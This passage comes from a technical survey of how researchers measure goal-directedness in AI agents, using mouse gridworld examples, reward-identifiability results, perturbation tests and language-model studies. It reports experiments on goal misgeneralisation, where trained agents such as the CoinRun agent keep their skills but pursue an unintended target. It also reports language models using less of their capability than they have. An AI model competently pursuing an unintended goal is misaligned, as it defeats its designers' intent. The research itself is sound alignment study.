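MacDermott and colleagues also object that the verdict is yes or no, whereas Dennett's view suggests that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Suppose a mouse on the ice goes right 51% of the time when $q = 0.9$ and 49% of the time when $q = 0.1$. It adapts in the right direction, so with enough data its move would count as a decision, just like the move of a mouse that always chooses best. But its maximum-entropy goal-directedness is only about 0.0002, compared with 0.69 for the other mouse. The experimenter would need roughly 10,000 trials with each value of $q$ to reliably detect the difference between 51% and 49%, so the verdict would depend on how many trials they ran.

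Another objection is that Kenton and colleagues treat a utility as a variable in the world that an experimenter can measure and change. MEG is closer to Dennett because it treats the utility as a hypothesis about the system.

The last objection is that the method is theoretical, while MEG is easy to implement. Replying to another comment, Kenton roughly estimated that the effort required grows with the square of the number of variables, far more slowly than the number of experiments described in the previous section. Everitt accepted that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He sees the work's value as mainly conceptual, and thinks it is enough that someone could run the experiment in principle.

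### Accidents and habits

The main advantage of interventions is that they reveal when a policy only looks goal-directed by accident. If $q$ stays at 0.9, the frozen mouse and a mouse that keeps learning both go right every time and have a MEG of 0.69 toward the cheese, so more trials under the same conditions can't distinguish them. If the experimenter lowers $q$ to 0.1, the learner switches to the left, while the frozen mouse keeps going right. An observer could also see this difference without intervening, but would have to wait for $q$ to change for some other reason.

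The same approach can distinguish a goal from a reflex in the original mouse world, where the mouse can see the cheese. The experimenter could install a floor that carries the mouse opposite to its step. A mouse that turns toward the cheese by reflex would miss it every time, while a mouse that pursues the cheese and can learn about the floor would start stepping away from it. Changing how often the cheese appears on the right doesn't help, because turning toward the cheese is the best rule whatever the odds.

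MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations that a system normally encounters, so the score may not apply in other situations. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions may fix this problem, but they leave it for future work.

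In the ice example, suppose the experimenter sets $q$ to 0.9 in half the trials and 0.1 in the other half, lets the learner adapt to each, and includes $q$ in what the mouse's move can depend on. The learner gets the cheese 70% of the time, which is the best possible rate, so its score is still 0.69. The frozen mouse gets it half the time, as a random mover would, so its score is 0.

### Experiments with adaptive agents

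The closest thing to an implementation is in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which tests a related idea. It proves that an observer can work out the causal structure of an environment from how an agent adapts to interventions on it. In its main example, a doctor chooses treatments for patients who may have one or both of two diseases. The observer can't see the diseases, but can remove one from the population and see only how the doctor's treatment policy changes. From these changes, the observer can work out how common the diseases are, alone and together, and whether one causes the other.

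The researchers tested this with simulated agents whose regret, or shortfall from the best possible result, stayed below a chosen limit. In each environment, the agent made the optimal decision, unless the other decision also kept regret within the limit, in which case it chose between the two at random. The observer identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the limit was fairly large. This suggests that Kenton and colleagues' procedure might also tolerate agents that aren't optimal. However, the simulated agents were certain to adapt, because the researchers calculated new decisions for every environment. The observer also knew from the start which variable was the decision and what the utility was, both of which *Discovering Agents* tries to find out.

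Later work by the same group considers how much an observer can predict without intervening. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an AI system weakly predictable after a change in its environment if the observer can prove that at least one action would be suboptimal. This is a modest requirement, since several other actions may remain possible. Ånestrand's master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024), which Everitt co-supervised, analyses how goal-directed behaviour emerges over time in systems with learning agents.

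Nobody seems to have published a test of the full procedure on trained systems in a gridworld. The mouse on ice would be an easy place to start, since a researcher could train new learners for each combination of $p$ and $q$, including the values of 0.5 that test for terminal arrows. The researcher could then measure how often real learners miss a change because they have stopped exploring, and how often they break ties in ways that mislead the procedure.

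## Policies that are near-optimal for many goals

An observer can be almost certain that a system is pursuing some goal without knowing which one. How strongly behaviour suggests that a system has a goal is therefore a separate question from how clearly it identifies that goal.

### Before and after a fork

Suppose a mouse starts at the bottom of a T-shaped corridor, five steps below the junction. Cheese is at the end of the left arm and water is at the end of the right. Each turn the mouse tries one of four moves, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. An observer thinks that cheese and water are equally likely to be the goal and models the mouse as epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which gives each of the three wrong moves a probability of 1/30.

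| Moves so far | Probability that the goal is cheese | Likelihood compared with random movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Five up | 0.5 | 605 times higher |
| Five up, one left | 0.964 | 1,130 times higher |
| Five up, two left | 0.9986 | 3,920 times higher |

The five steps up the corridor are strong evidence that the mouse has a goal, but they don't favour either goal, because going up is the best move for both. The first step left is 27 times as likely if the mouse wants cheese as it is under the other goal, but it adds less evidence that the mouse has a goal than any earlier step. The observer couldn't predict which way the mouse would turn, so the two-goal model gave this step a probability of only 0.47, compared with 0.25 for random movement.

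The walk up the corridor still helps to identify the goal if the observer doesn't know the error rate. With Orseau and colleagues' average over every $\varepsilon$, the probability that a mouse wants cheese is 0.75 if it starts at the junction and steps left, and 0.95 if it walks five steps straight up before stepping left. The probability is higher after the walk because walking straight up shows that the mouse rarely makes mistakes.

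### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The observer at the fork had only two candidate rewards to consider. When the candidates are not limited to a short list, even complete knowledge of the policy may not identify the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this ambiguity in terms of the changes to a reward that leave the observed behaviour unchanged.

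The simplest is the change of scale discussed earlier, which matters only if the observer has fixed $\beta$ in advance. Another is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any endless path, after discounting, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the next step's $-\Phi(s)$. This leaves only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, so every path from that state gains or loses the same amount. The earlier bonus of 0.9 for entering a square and penalty of 1 for leaving it is an example, with $\Phi = 1$ on that square and 0 elsewhere.

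When moves have random outcomes, the rewards for those outcomes can also be changed without affecting which policies are optimal, as long as each move's average reward stays the same. On the icy floor, where a step to the right succeeds three times in four, a reward of 1 for trying to go right is equivalent to 4/3 for succeeding and 0 for slipping. The reward for a transition that can't happen can take any value, so a mouse's behavior in the T-shaped corridor gives no evidence about its reward for walking through the wall.

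Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the full set of rewards for a Boltzmann policy of the soft kind that MEG uses. If the observer knows $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the transition rule, the possible rewards are

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. It turns out to be the soft value function, which the policy doesn't reveal. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 40 independent numbers, so 10 remain free.

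The choice of $v$ determines how much of a move's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows. If $v$ is 0 everywhere, the reward for each move is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)/\beta$, and the future doesn't matter. A mouse that walks up the corridor to reach distant cheese can therefore have exactly the same policy as a mouse that enjoys each step.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same result in the intended use. This ambiguity is harmless for measuring how strongly behaviour points to some goal, because rewards that produce the same Boltzmann policies predict the observed moves equally well. It can matter a lot for predicting what the mouse will do in a rebuilt maze. The mouse that enjoys each step would keep the same policy whatever its moves led to, while the mouse that wants cheese would look for a new route.

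Making the reward depend only on the square removes most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that if moves are deterministic, a Boltzmann policy then determines the reward up to a constant, provided that a chain links every pair of squares. Each pair of neighbours in the chain must be reachable in one step from a common square. A chessboard on which every move leads to a square of the other colour does not meet this condition. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white square does not change the policy. If the mouse can bump into a wall and stay where it is, the colours are linked and this ambiguity disappears.

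### What a second environment adds

Suppose a mouse at a junction can step left to a crumb worth $r$ or right toward cheese worth $c$, which it reaches one turn later. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of going right are $\gamma c - r$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the mouse goes right 69% of the time, the log-odds are 0.8, which fits both $c = 2$, $r = 1$ and $c = 1$, $r = 0.1$. If the same mouse, or another with the same tastes, goes right half the time when $\gamma = 0.5$, then $0.5c - r = 0$, and the only solution to both equations is $c = 2$ and $r = 1$.

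As mentioned earlier, a second discount factor or environment can identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues tested this in a random world with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only a policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that were wrong but reproduced the policy almost perfectly. When it also had a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

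The second setting has to be quite different from the first, because estimates of a policy are never exact. Instead of changing the discount factor, the experimenter could delay the cheese by one more turn. The log-odds would then be $0.81c - r$, and the mouse would go right 65% of the time. If the experimenter measured 67%, an error of two percentage points, the inferred value of the cheese would fall from 2 to about 1.0. With the discount factor of 0.5, the same error would lower it only to 1.8.

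### Breadth as a measure

Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, call a policy goal-directed if it is well modelled as near-optimal for many sparse rewards. They reason that such a policy has to work across many situations and tasks, and so probably chooses actions for their consequences.

They define three ways to draw a policy at random:

- uniform policy sampling, which picks every action at random
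- uniform reward sampling, which gives every transition or state a random reward between −1 and 1 and then finds an optimal or near-optimal policy
- uniform sparsity sampling, which does the same but gives only some transitions or states a substantial reward

The score compares two of these methods. For example,

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

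A policy scores 2 if random rewards produce it twice as often as random choice does. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, an earlier forum post, based its definition of coherence on sampling from random rewards.

Even with 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million deterministic policies, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio instead of counting. They generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train a classifier to tell which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a policy probability $p$ of coming from the first method, the estimated ratio for that policy is $p/(1-p)$ by Bayes' rule.

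A mouse in the three-square corridor has only eight deterministic policies, so the ratios can be calculated exactly. In the table, rewards are on squares, with sparse rewards on a single square. The discount factor is 0.9, and ties are broken at random.

| Moves in the left, middle and right square | Behaviour | Dense rewards against random policies | Sparse rewards against random policies | Sparse against dense rewards |
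|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left, or the mirror image | Goes to one end and stays | 2.53 | 2.00 | 0.79 |
| Right, left, left, or the mirror image | Paces between the middle and one end | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Left, left, right, or the mirror image | Stays at whichever end it reaches | 0.13 | 0.67 | 5.00 |
| Right, left, right, or the mirror image | Paces on one side, stays at the other end | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

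The scores rank the policies sensibly in some ways. The last pair, which is optimal only for a constant reward, gets 0. But the mouse that always steps right gets the highest score in the first two columns, whether it is pursuing a goal or acting on reflex. The score also depends on where the goal is. A mouse going to cheese at an end scores 2.53, while one going to cheese in the middle scores 1.33, only because a mouse can stay at an end by walking into the wall but can't stay in the middle.

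A mouse that avoids a cat in the middle square by staying at whichever end it reaches pursues its goal perfectly but scores worst, with 0.13 for dense rewards against an average of 1 for random policies. It does count as goal-directed when sparse rewards are compared with dense ones, because a single penalty in the middle explains its behaviour and few dense rewards do.

### What the classifiers learned

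Xu and Rivera first tested the idea on 10,000 random worlds with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one action that left the state unchanged. They assigned rewards to a random number of transitions, found optimal policies for half of the worlds, and gave the other half random policies. They used a logistic regression and a small neural network as classifiers.

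The inputs were either the raw policy and transition table or hand-designed features. The features were the number of steps before the policy starts repeating itself, the length of the loop it ends up in, the number of states it could reach in one step from those it visits, and whether it stays put. Staying put was the most useful feature for telling optimal policies from random ones, followed by the number of reachable states. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did little better than the logistic regression.

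Staying put is informative because a random policy does so in at least a quarter of the states on average, while an optimal one does so only where staying is worthwhile. In the corridor, a random mouse stays put in an average of 1 of the 3 squares, compared with 0.7 squares for a mouse whose policy is optimal for a random dense reward. However, a mouse that always moves out of habit would also look optimal on this feature.

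The classifiers could not reliably separate sparse from dense rewards in these worlds, although sparsity is supposed to distinguish simple goals from contrived ones. The method also depended on the structure of the world. When Xu and Rivera drew the transition probabilities at random, 10,000 random rewards led to almost as many different optimal policies, and the most common one occurred at most three times. If these worlds also had about a million policies, 10,000 uniform draws would give a similar result. The sample was therefore too small to detect modest differences in how many rewards each policy was optimal for, but it showed no large ones.

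The researchers then used Taxi, a standard game with 500 states and 6 actions in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on rewards for 1% of the states, with tiny random rewards elsewhere to break ties. A graph neural network learned to tell the two groups apart, with a test loss below 0.2 (guessing gives about 0.69). They also trained classifiers to separate policies for dense rewards from random policies.

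The test was whether these classifiers would give sensible scores to other kinds of policies in the same game.

| Policies tested | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game's own reward | High, and fairly sparse | High against random policies, but rated as dense |
| Improved by a search through possible future moves | Higher than before the search | Roughly the same |
| Altered to move in about half of the states where they had stayed put | Lower | Higher |
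| Altered in 70 to 80 states so that they got stuck in loops | Lower | Roughly the same |

Xu and Rivera suggest that the game's own reward looks dense because the taxi can earn the 20 points for a delivery only once, while a policy trained on a sparse random reward can collect that reward repeatedly. The result also depended on the definition of sparse, since every kind of test policy looked much sparser when the training rewards covered 10% of the states instead of 1%.

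The most informative test swapped the actions in pairs in every state. With Taxi's numbering, this exchanges south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off, so a taxi that drove toward its passenger now drives away. The classifiers' ratings didn't change. A taxi that stayed put before the swap still does, and Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays put. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, an earlier forum post on this work, reported that the classifiers correctly predicted new cases, but Xu and Rivera call the tests inconclusive in their paper.

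The last experiment used Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. To imitate sparse and dense rewards, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies on either one random token of each text or all of its tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations for one set of maths problems could separate the copies fine-tuned on another set. The experiment covered only one base model. It shows that training on fewer tokens leaves a detectable trace in the activations, but this does not establish that a model has a goal.

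Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems can implement the same goal in many different ways, so there may be no internal pattern that holds across systems for a classifier to detect. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second classifier couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This doesn't refute the Llama result, because activations may be more informative than weights.

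### Competence or lack of information

There are two ways to interpret a policy that is near-optimal for many rewards. One is that it is good at things that help with almost any goal. Xu and Rivera base this view on work by Turner and colleagues, who measure the power of a state by its average optimal value over many rewards. Suppose each arm of the T-shaped corridor ends in a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, a mouse at the junction can expect 2/3 because it can choose the better arm. A mouse confined to one arm can expect 1/2. Walking to the junction is therefore useful for many goals.

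The other interpretation is that the rewards are easy to satisfy or that the behaviour is weak evidence about the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse next to a black hole, which ends up inside it whichever way it moves. Every policy is then optimal for every reward that depends only on the outcome. The comparison with random policies accounts for this, because optimising for random rewards produces each policy no more often than random choice does, so the score is 1. This works only if the program breaks ties at random. If it always chose the first of several equally good actions, the resulting policy would look goal-directed.

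The comparison doesn't help with the other problem, which is that the same behavior can be optimal for several goals. Walking up the corridor is optimal for both cheese and water, so it doesn't reveal which one the mouse wants. A high score therefore suggests that the policy would serve many goals, but the policy may not be pursuing any of them. Xu and Rivera also suggest that policies that are optimal for many rewards tend to be easy to redirect to new ones. The mouse that always steps right is a counterexample if it does so by reflex, since it has the highest score in the corridor but would keep stepping right whatever the reward.

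### This cheese, any cheese, food

A mouse that turns left at a fork toward a piece of cheese could have that piece, any cheese or any food as its goal. In a corridor with one piece of cheese and no other food, all three goals predict the same moves. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general answer to which goal the mouse has without precise definitions of the goals, because a longer list of conditions can always replace a shorter one.

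An experimenter can separate the two goals by giving the mouse a choice. Suppose the original piece of cheese is in the right arm and a new piece is in the left. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a mouse that wants the original piece goes left with probability 1/30, while a mouse that wants any cheese goes left with probability 0.45. Seeing the mouse step left once therefore multiplies the odds of "any cheese" over "this piece" by 13.5.

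To test whether a policy seeks cheese in particular or food in general, the experimenter can put cheese on the left and bread on the right. A cheese-seeker goes left with probability 0.9 and a food-seeker with probability 0.45, so each step left only doubles the odds in favour of cheese. A single step toward the bread would multiply the odds in favour of food by 13.5. A broad goal allows more behaviour but predicts each move less sharply, so evidence against it builds up gradually, while evidence against a narrow goal can become strong almost at once. The same effect explains why the best-fitting goal in CliffWorld was narrower than the goal region.

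How a researcher divides up the goals also affects the answer at the fork. If the list contains "this cheese", "any cheese", "food" and "water", each with a probability of 1/4, the observer starts out 75% sure that the mouse will turn left, although nothing about the mouse has changed. This is the same problem as counting identical doors as separate options. A researcher can avoid it by first dividing the prior between the two arms, then dividing each arm's share among the goals that lead there.

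Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a score only describes how well a model fits a system. The problem of grain affects which goal we attribute to a system more than how strong the evidence is that it has one, because descriptions of the goal that predict the same moves fit those moves equally well. But the descriptions may predict different moves later. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. As long as all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, we can't tell from the mouse's moves whether it would go to white cheese or to a lemon.

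## Competence in changed environments

In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes the environment, for example by moving the goal, the walls or the starting square, and checks whether the unchanged policy still reaches the goal. A fixed routine that worked in the original environment will usually fail in the new one, while a policy that pursues the goal will take a different route. Similarly, an experimenter can put out a white cheese and a lemon to find out whether a mouse wants cheese or anything yellow.

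Kenton and colleagues let a system learn about each change before they test it. A perturbation test freezes the policy, so the system has to detect the change during the test. Suppose the experimenter installs the floor that moves the mouse in the opposite direction to its step. The seeker misses the cheese every time, but only because it can't know about the floor.

A system may also notice a change in its environment but lack the skill to deal with it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in gridworlds mostly hidden by fog that lifted as the model moved around. Both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced their steps and headed for dead ends they had already seen. GPT-OSS-20B also walked into walls. An observer who counted only successes might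 have concluded that neither model was very goal-directed. The paper attributed the failures to a lack of training on similar problems and returned to grids that the model could see in full.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) names the two kinds of failure. In capability misgeneralisation, the policy acts incompetently in the new situation. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently pursues an unintended goal. If a policy plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding, improving the world model will reduce incompetence. But if the reward model is wrong, the improvement will also make the policy better at reaching the wrong goal.

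### Agents that kept their skills and pursued the wrong target

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in 2022. They trained neural networks to play video games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right end. The researchers then put it in random places.

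| Game | Training | Changed world | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials |
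| Keys and Chests | Points for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through mazes, so they had kept their skills. The Keys and Chests agent sometimes even tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The agent in the maze with a line is a less clear case. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so its choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines.

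More varied training helped. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels made the agent go for it much more often. In another maze experiment, the cheese appeared at random places within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably marked the cheese's location.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall at the end permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 trials. The network's critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and the presence of a coin did not clearly change its estimates. A measure based on behaviour would therefore attribute the goal "go right" to the network, while one based on the critic would attribute the goal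 "be at the wall".

In their formal definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it gets little reward in the changed world and the agent mixture predicts its moves there better on average than the device mixture does. In their gridworld check, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log-likelihood of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. A path to the goal's new location had 10.5 and 30.5. Both paths clearly count as an agent's, so the definition distinguishes them only by reward.

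The policy that mostly wandered at random scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, about the same as the 69.3 that random guessing gives over 50 steps. The definition gives the expected result in all three cases, but the researchers scripted these paths and did not apply the calculation to the networks that played CoinRun.

### Does the agent have to be able to reach the intended goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system and doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. The system's behaviour must be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. The system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which Langosco and colleagues do not require.

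This condition is hard to check even for CoinRun. The agent can jump and dodge well enough to reach a coin in the middle of a level, but Langosco and colleagues suggest that it might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. If recognising the coin counts as a capability and the agent lacks it, the agent's failure is not goal misgeneralisation under the broader definition. The agent did miss the coin a little less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

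*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, defines goal misgeneralisation using a second reward function. The agent acts like a maximiser of this reward in both the training and test worlds, but a maximiser of the true reward would act differently in the test worlds. This definition is too broad if taken literally, because the rewards can depend on actions. A reward for exactly the moves a policy makes will always qualify, so a policy that moves aimlessly in the new world would count as pursuing a wrong goal. The comparison with the device mixture guards against this.

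Accounts of what causes goal misgeneralization also seem to conflict, but they can both be right because they mean different kinds of diversity in training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives a lack of diversity as one possible cause. Langosco and colleagues say that training has to be diverse for the problem to arise, since otherwise the agent doesn't learn skills that still work after the environment changes. The CoinRun agent learned to play by training on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the right end in all of them.

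### A language model in a gridworld

The 2026 language model study tests GPT-OSS-20B, which nobody trained for the task. The model received each grid as text, with one symbol per square, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time. The grids came from MiniGrid, a toolkit for building gridworlds, and were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side. They had six densities of walls, from an open grid to a maze without loops. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each. They stopped a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest path.

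The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. A random mover would also do worse in a maze, where only one of the four moves is ever optimal, than on an open grid, where two often are. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always moving optimally, the model scored about 0.56 in mazes, so it was far from random even in the hardest worlds.

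The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes kept the grids equally difficult, but a model with a habit such as heading for the lower right would do worse on some of the new grids. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither success nor the share of optimal moves changed significantly. The smallest of the eight p-values was 0.18, and the estimated effects were small. This is good evidence against a simple directional habit.

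The model did less well at ignoring objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward it. In another world, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. Its success rate was 71%, compared with 76% in the same world without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be chance.

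The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games it read about in training. The instructions could also be responsible, since they explained how to use keys and doors. A test with a neutral object, or with instructions describing the key as useless, would help separate the two explanations. In the world with two paths, the routes were equally good, so going for the key shows a preference between them and isn't evidence against pursuit of the goal.

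### What the model's activations contained

A system with a mistaken picture of the world may make a wrong move that would be right if the picture were accurate. To look for such mistakes, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activations. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing.

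A probe with one hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares, and for 76% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for 39%. The decoded maps usually included the true positions of the model and the goal but also marked neighbouring squares. The probe's best guess for either position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from 42% to 66%.

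The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial part of the model's failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 58% suggests. Going by the published percentages, about 8% of all moves were best only on the decoded map, while about 13% were best only on the true grid. So when the two disagreed, the moves fitted the true grid more often, except on the largest grids, where the two shares were about equal. Some of the errors in the maps probably come from the probe rather than the model. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal made the decoded maps account for more moves than the true grid did. But each extra position makes more moves count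 as correct, so some of this improvement is automatic.

The probes also don't show that the model uses the information they detect. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 runs. It did change when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

### Measuring against capability

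*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with lack of skill by measuring it separately. If $R$ is a system's average result on a task, the score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use of capabilities}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

For example, suppose a short-sighted mouse can tell where the cheese is 80% of the time when that is its only task. If it gets the cheese 70% of the time, its score is $(0.7-0.5)/(0.8-0.5) \approx 0.67$.

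The experiments used blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate the model's capability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices in which a builder made errors of this size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model could have achieved by measuring as carefully as it had when finding the height of one block.

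The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025, all since superseded. Most scored below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step toward building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain this, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation.

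The score also ranks models differently than their performance does. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so it got a lower score. The models' ranking by score was similar across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Encouragement improved the results of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested for this, but not to the level its capabilities allowed.

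The method assumes that a model does its best on the separate jobs. If it is careless on those too, the researchers will underestimate its capability and its score will be too high. The score also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that takes one measurement because its training favoured short answers may be pursuing the goal of giving short answers very well.

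### Every start and every goal

In a small enough world, a researcher can test every combination of start and goal. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* does this for policies that receive a goal square as part of their input. On an open 8 by 8 grid, this means testing 64 goals with 63 starts each. The 20 policies trained with the study's main method differed only in the random seed used for training. They reached the goal from 44% of starts on average, but individual policies ranged from 26% to 67%.

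For a fixed goal, each policy moves the agent from each square to exactly one next square. Every path therefore ends at the goal, at another square where the policy gets stuck, or in a loop. The paper defines the goal's local support as the share of its neighbours from which the policy moves the agent into the goal. If the local support is 0, no path can reach the goal, because the last step would have to come from a neighbour.

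Low support also predicts failure when it is above 0. The paper counts a goal as failed if the policy reaches it from fewer than a quarter of the starts. A rule that predicts failure whenever local support is at most 0.5 flagged 93% of the failures, and 92% of the goals it flagged failed. The rule needs only the moves from the squares next to the goal. High support doesn't guarantee success, since the policy's moves from distant squares may lead somewhere else.

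Across all the settings in the study, 54% of the 7,760 arrow graphs had most starts leading to a single wrong square or loop. In another 24%, the starts were divided among several wrong squares or loops. Most starts led to the goal in only 17% of the graphs.

A policy that ends up in the same wrong place from most starts may have misgeneralised its goal, or it may just get stuck there by repeatedly walking into a wall. The place predicts the policy's moves fairly well in both cases, but moving the intended goal would help to tell them apart. If the policy still heads for the same place, that place may be its real target. If the place changes with the intended goal, it more likely results from a flaw in what the policy has learned.

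### Averaging a score over changed worlds

Perturbation tests also address a weakness in maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which depends only on the situations a policy reaches. For example, suppose two doors lead to separate rooms, and in each room a mouse passes ten junctions with cheese on one side. The mouse always turns toward the cheese in the left room and turns at random in the right room. It scores $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.93$ if it enters by the left door and 0 if it enters by the right. These two policies differ in a single move, and adding junctions can make the gap between their scores arbitrarily large.

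If the experimenter instead puts the mouse in each room half the time, both policies get the same score. Fitting $\beta$ separately in each room and averaging gives $(6.93 + 0)/2 \approx 3.47$. Fitting one $\beta$ to both rooms gives 1.31, because the mouse then looks like one that gets 75% of the cheese in both rooms.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal would predict behaviour well across such changes, while a spurious one would do so only in the original setting. They don't give a formula. The one below is a new proposal and does not come from any of the papers discussed here:

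$$G_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \frac{\sum_w p_w\, S_w(\pi, \beta)}{\sum_w p_w\, M_w}$$

Each $w$ is a version of the world, and $p_w$ is its weight. $S_w(\pi,\beta)$ is how much better a Boltzmann policy for goal $U$ predicts the moves of $\pi$ in that world than random guessing does. $M_w$ is the highest value any policy could get there. The score is therefore between 0 and 1.

The goal and $\beta$ have to be the same in every world. Otherwise, a policy that reaches the cheese only in the original world could get credit there and avoid a penalty in the others. The Boltzmann policy also has to use the same information as the system under test. In a dark room where the mouse can't see the cheese, no policy does better than chance, so $S_w$ and $M_w$ are both 0 and the room doesn't affect the score.

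The table applies the formula to the mouse world, with equal weights. In the glass world, the cheese is behind a pane on one side or the other, and the mouse can reach it only through a door on the opposite side. The reflex mouse always steps toward the cheese.

| Policy | Cheese always on the right | Cheese on the right or left | The same, plus the glass world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker that uses the door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
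| Reflex mouse | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 80% seeker | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Right-goer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random mover | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoider | 0 | 0 | 0 |

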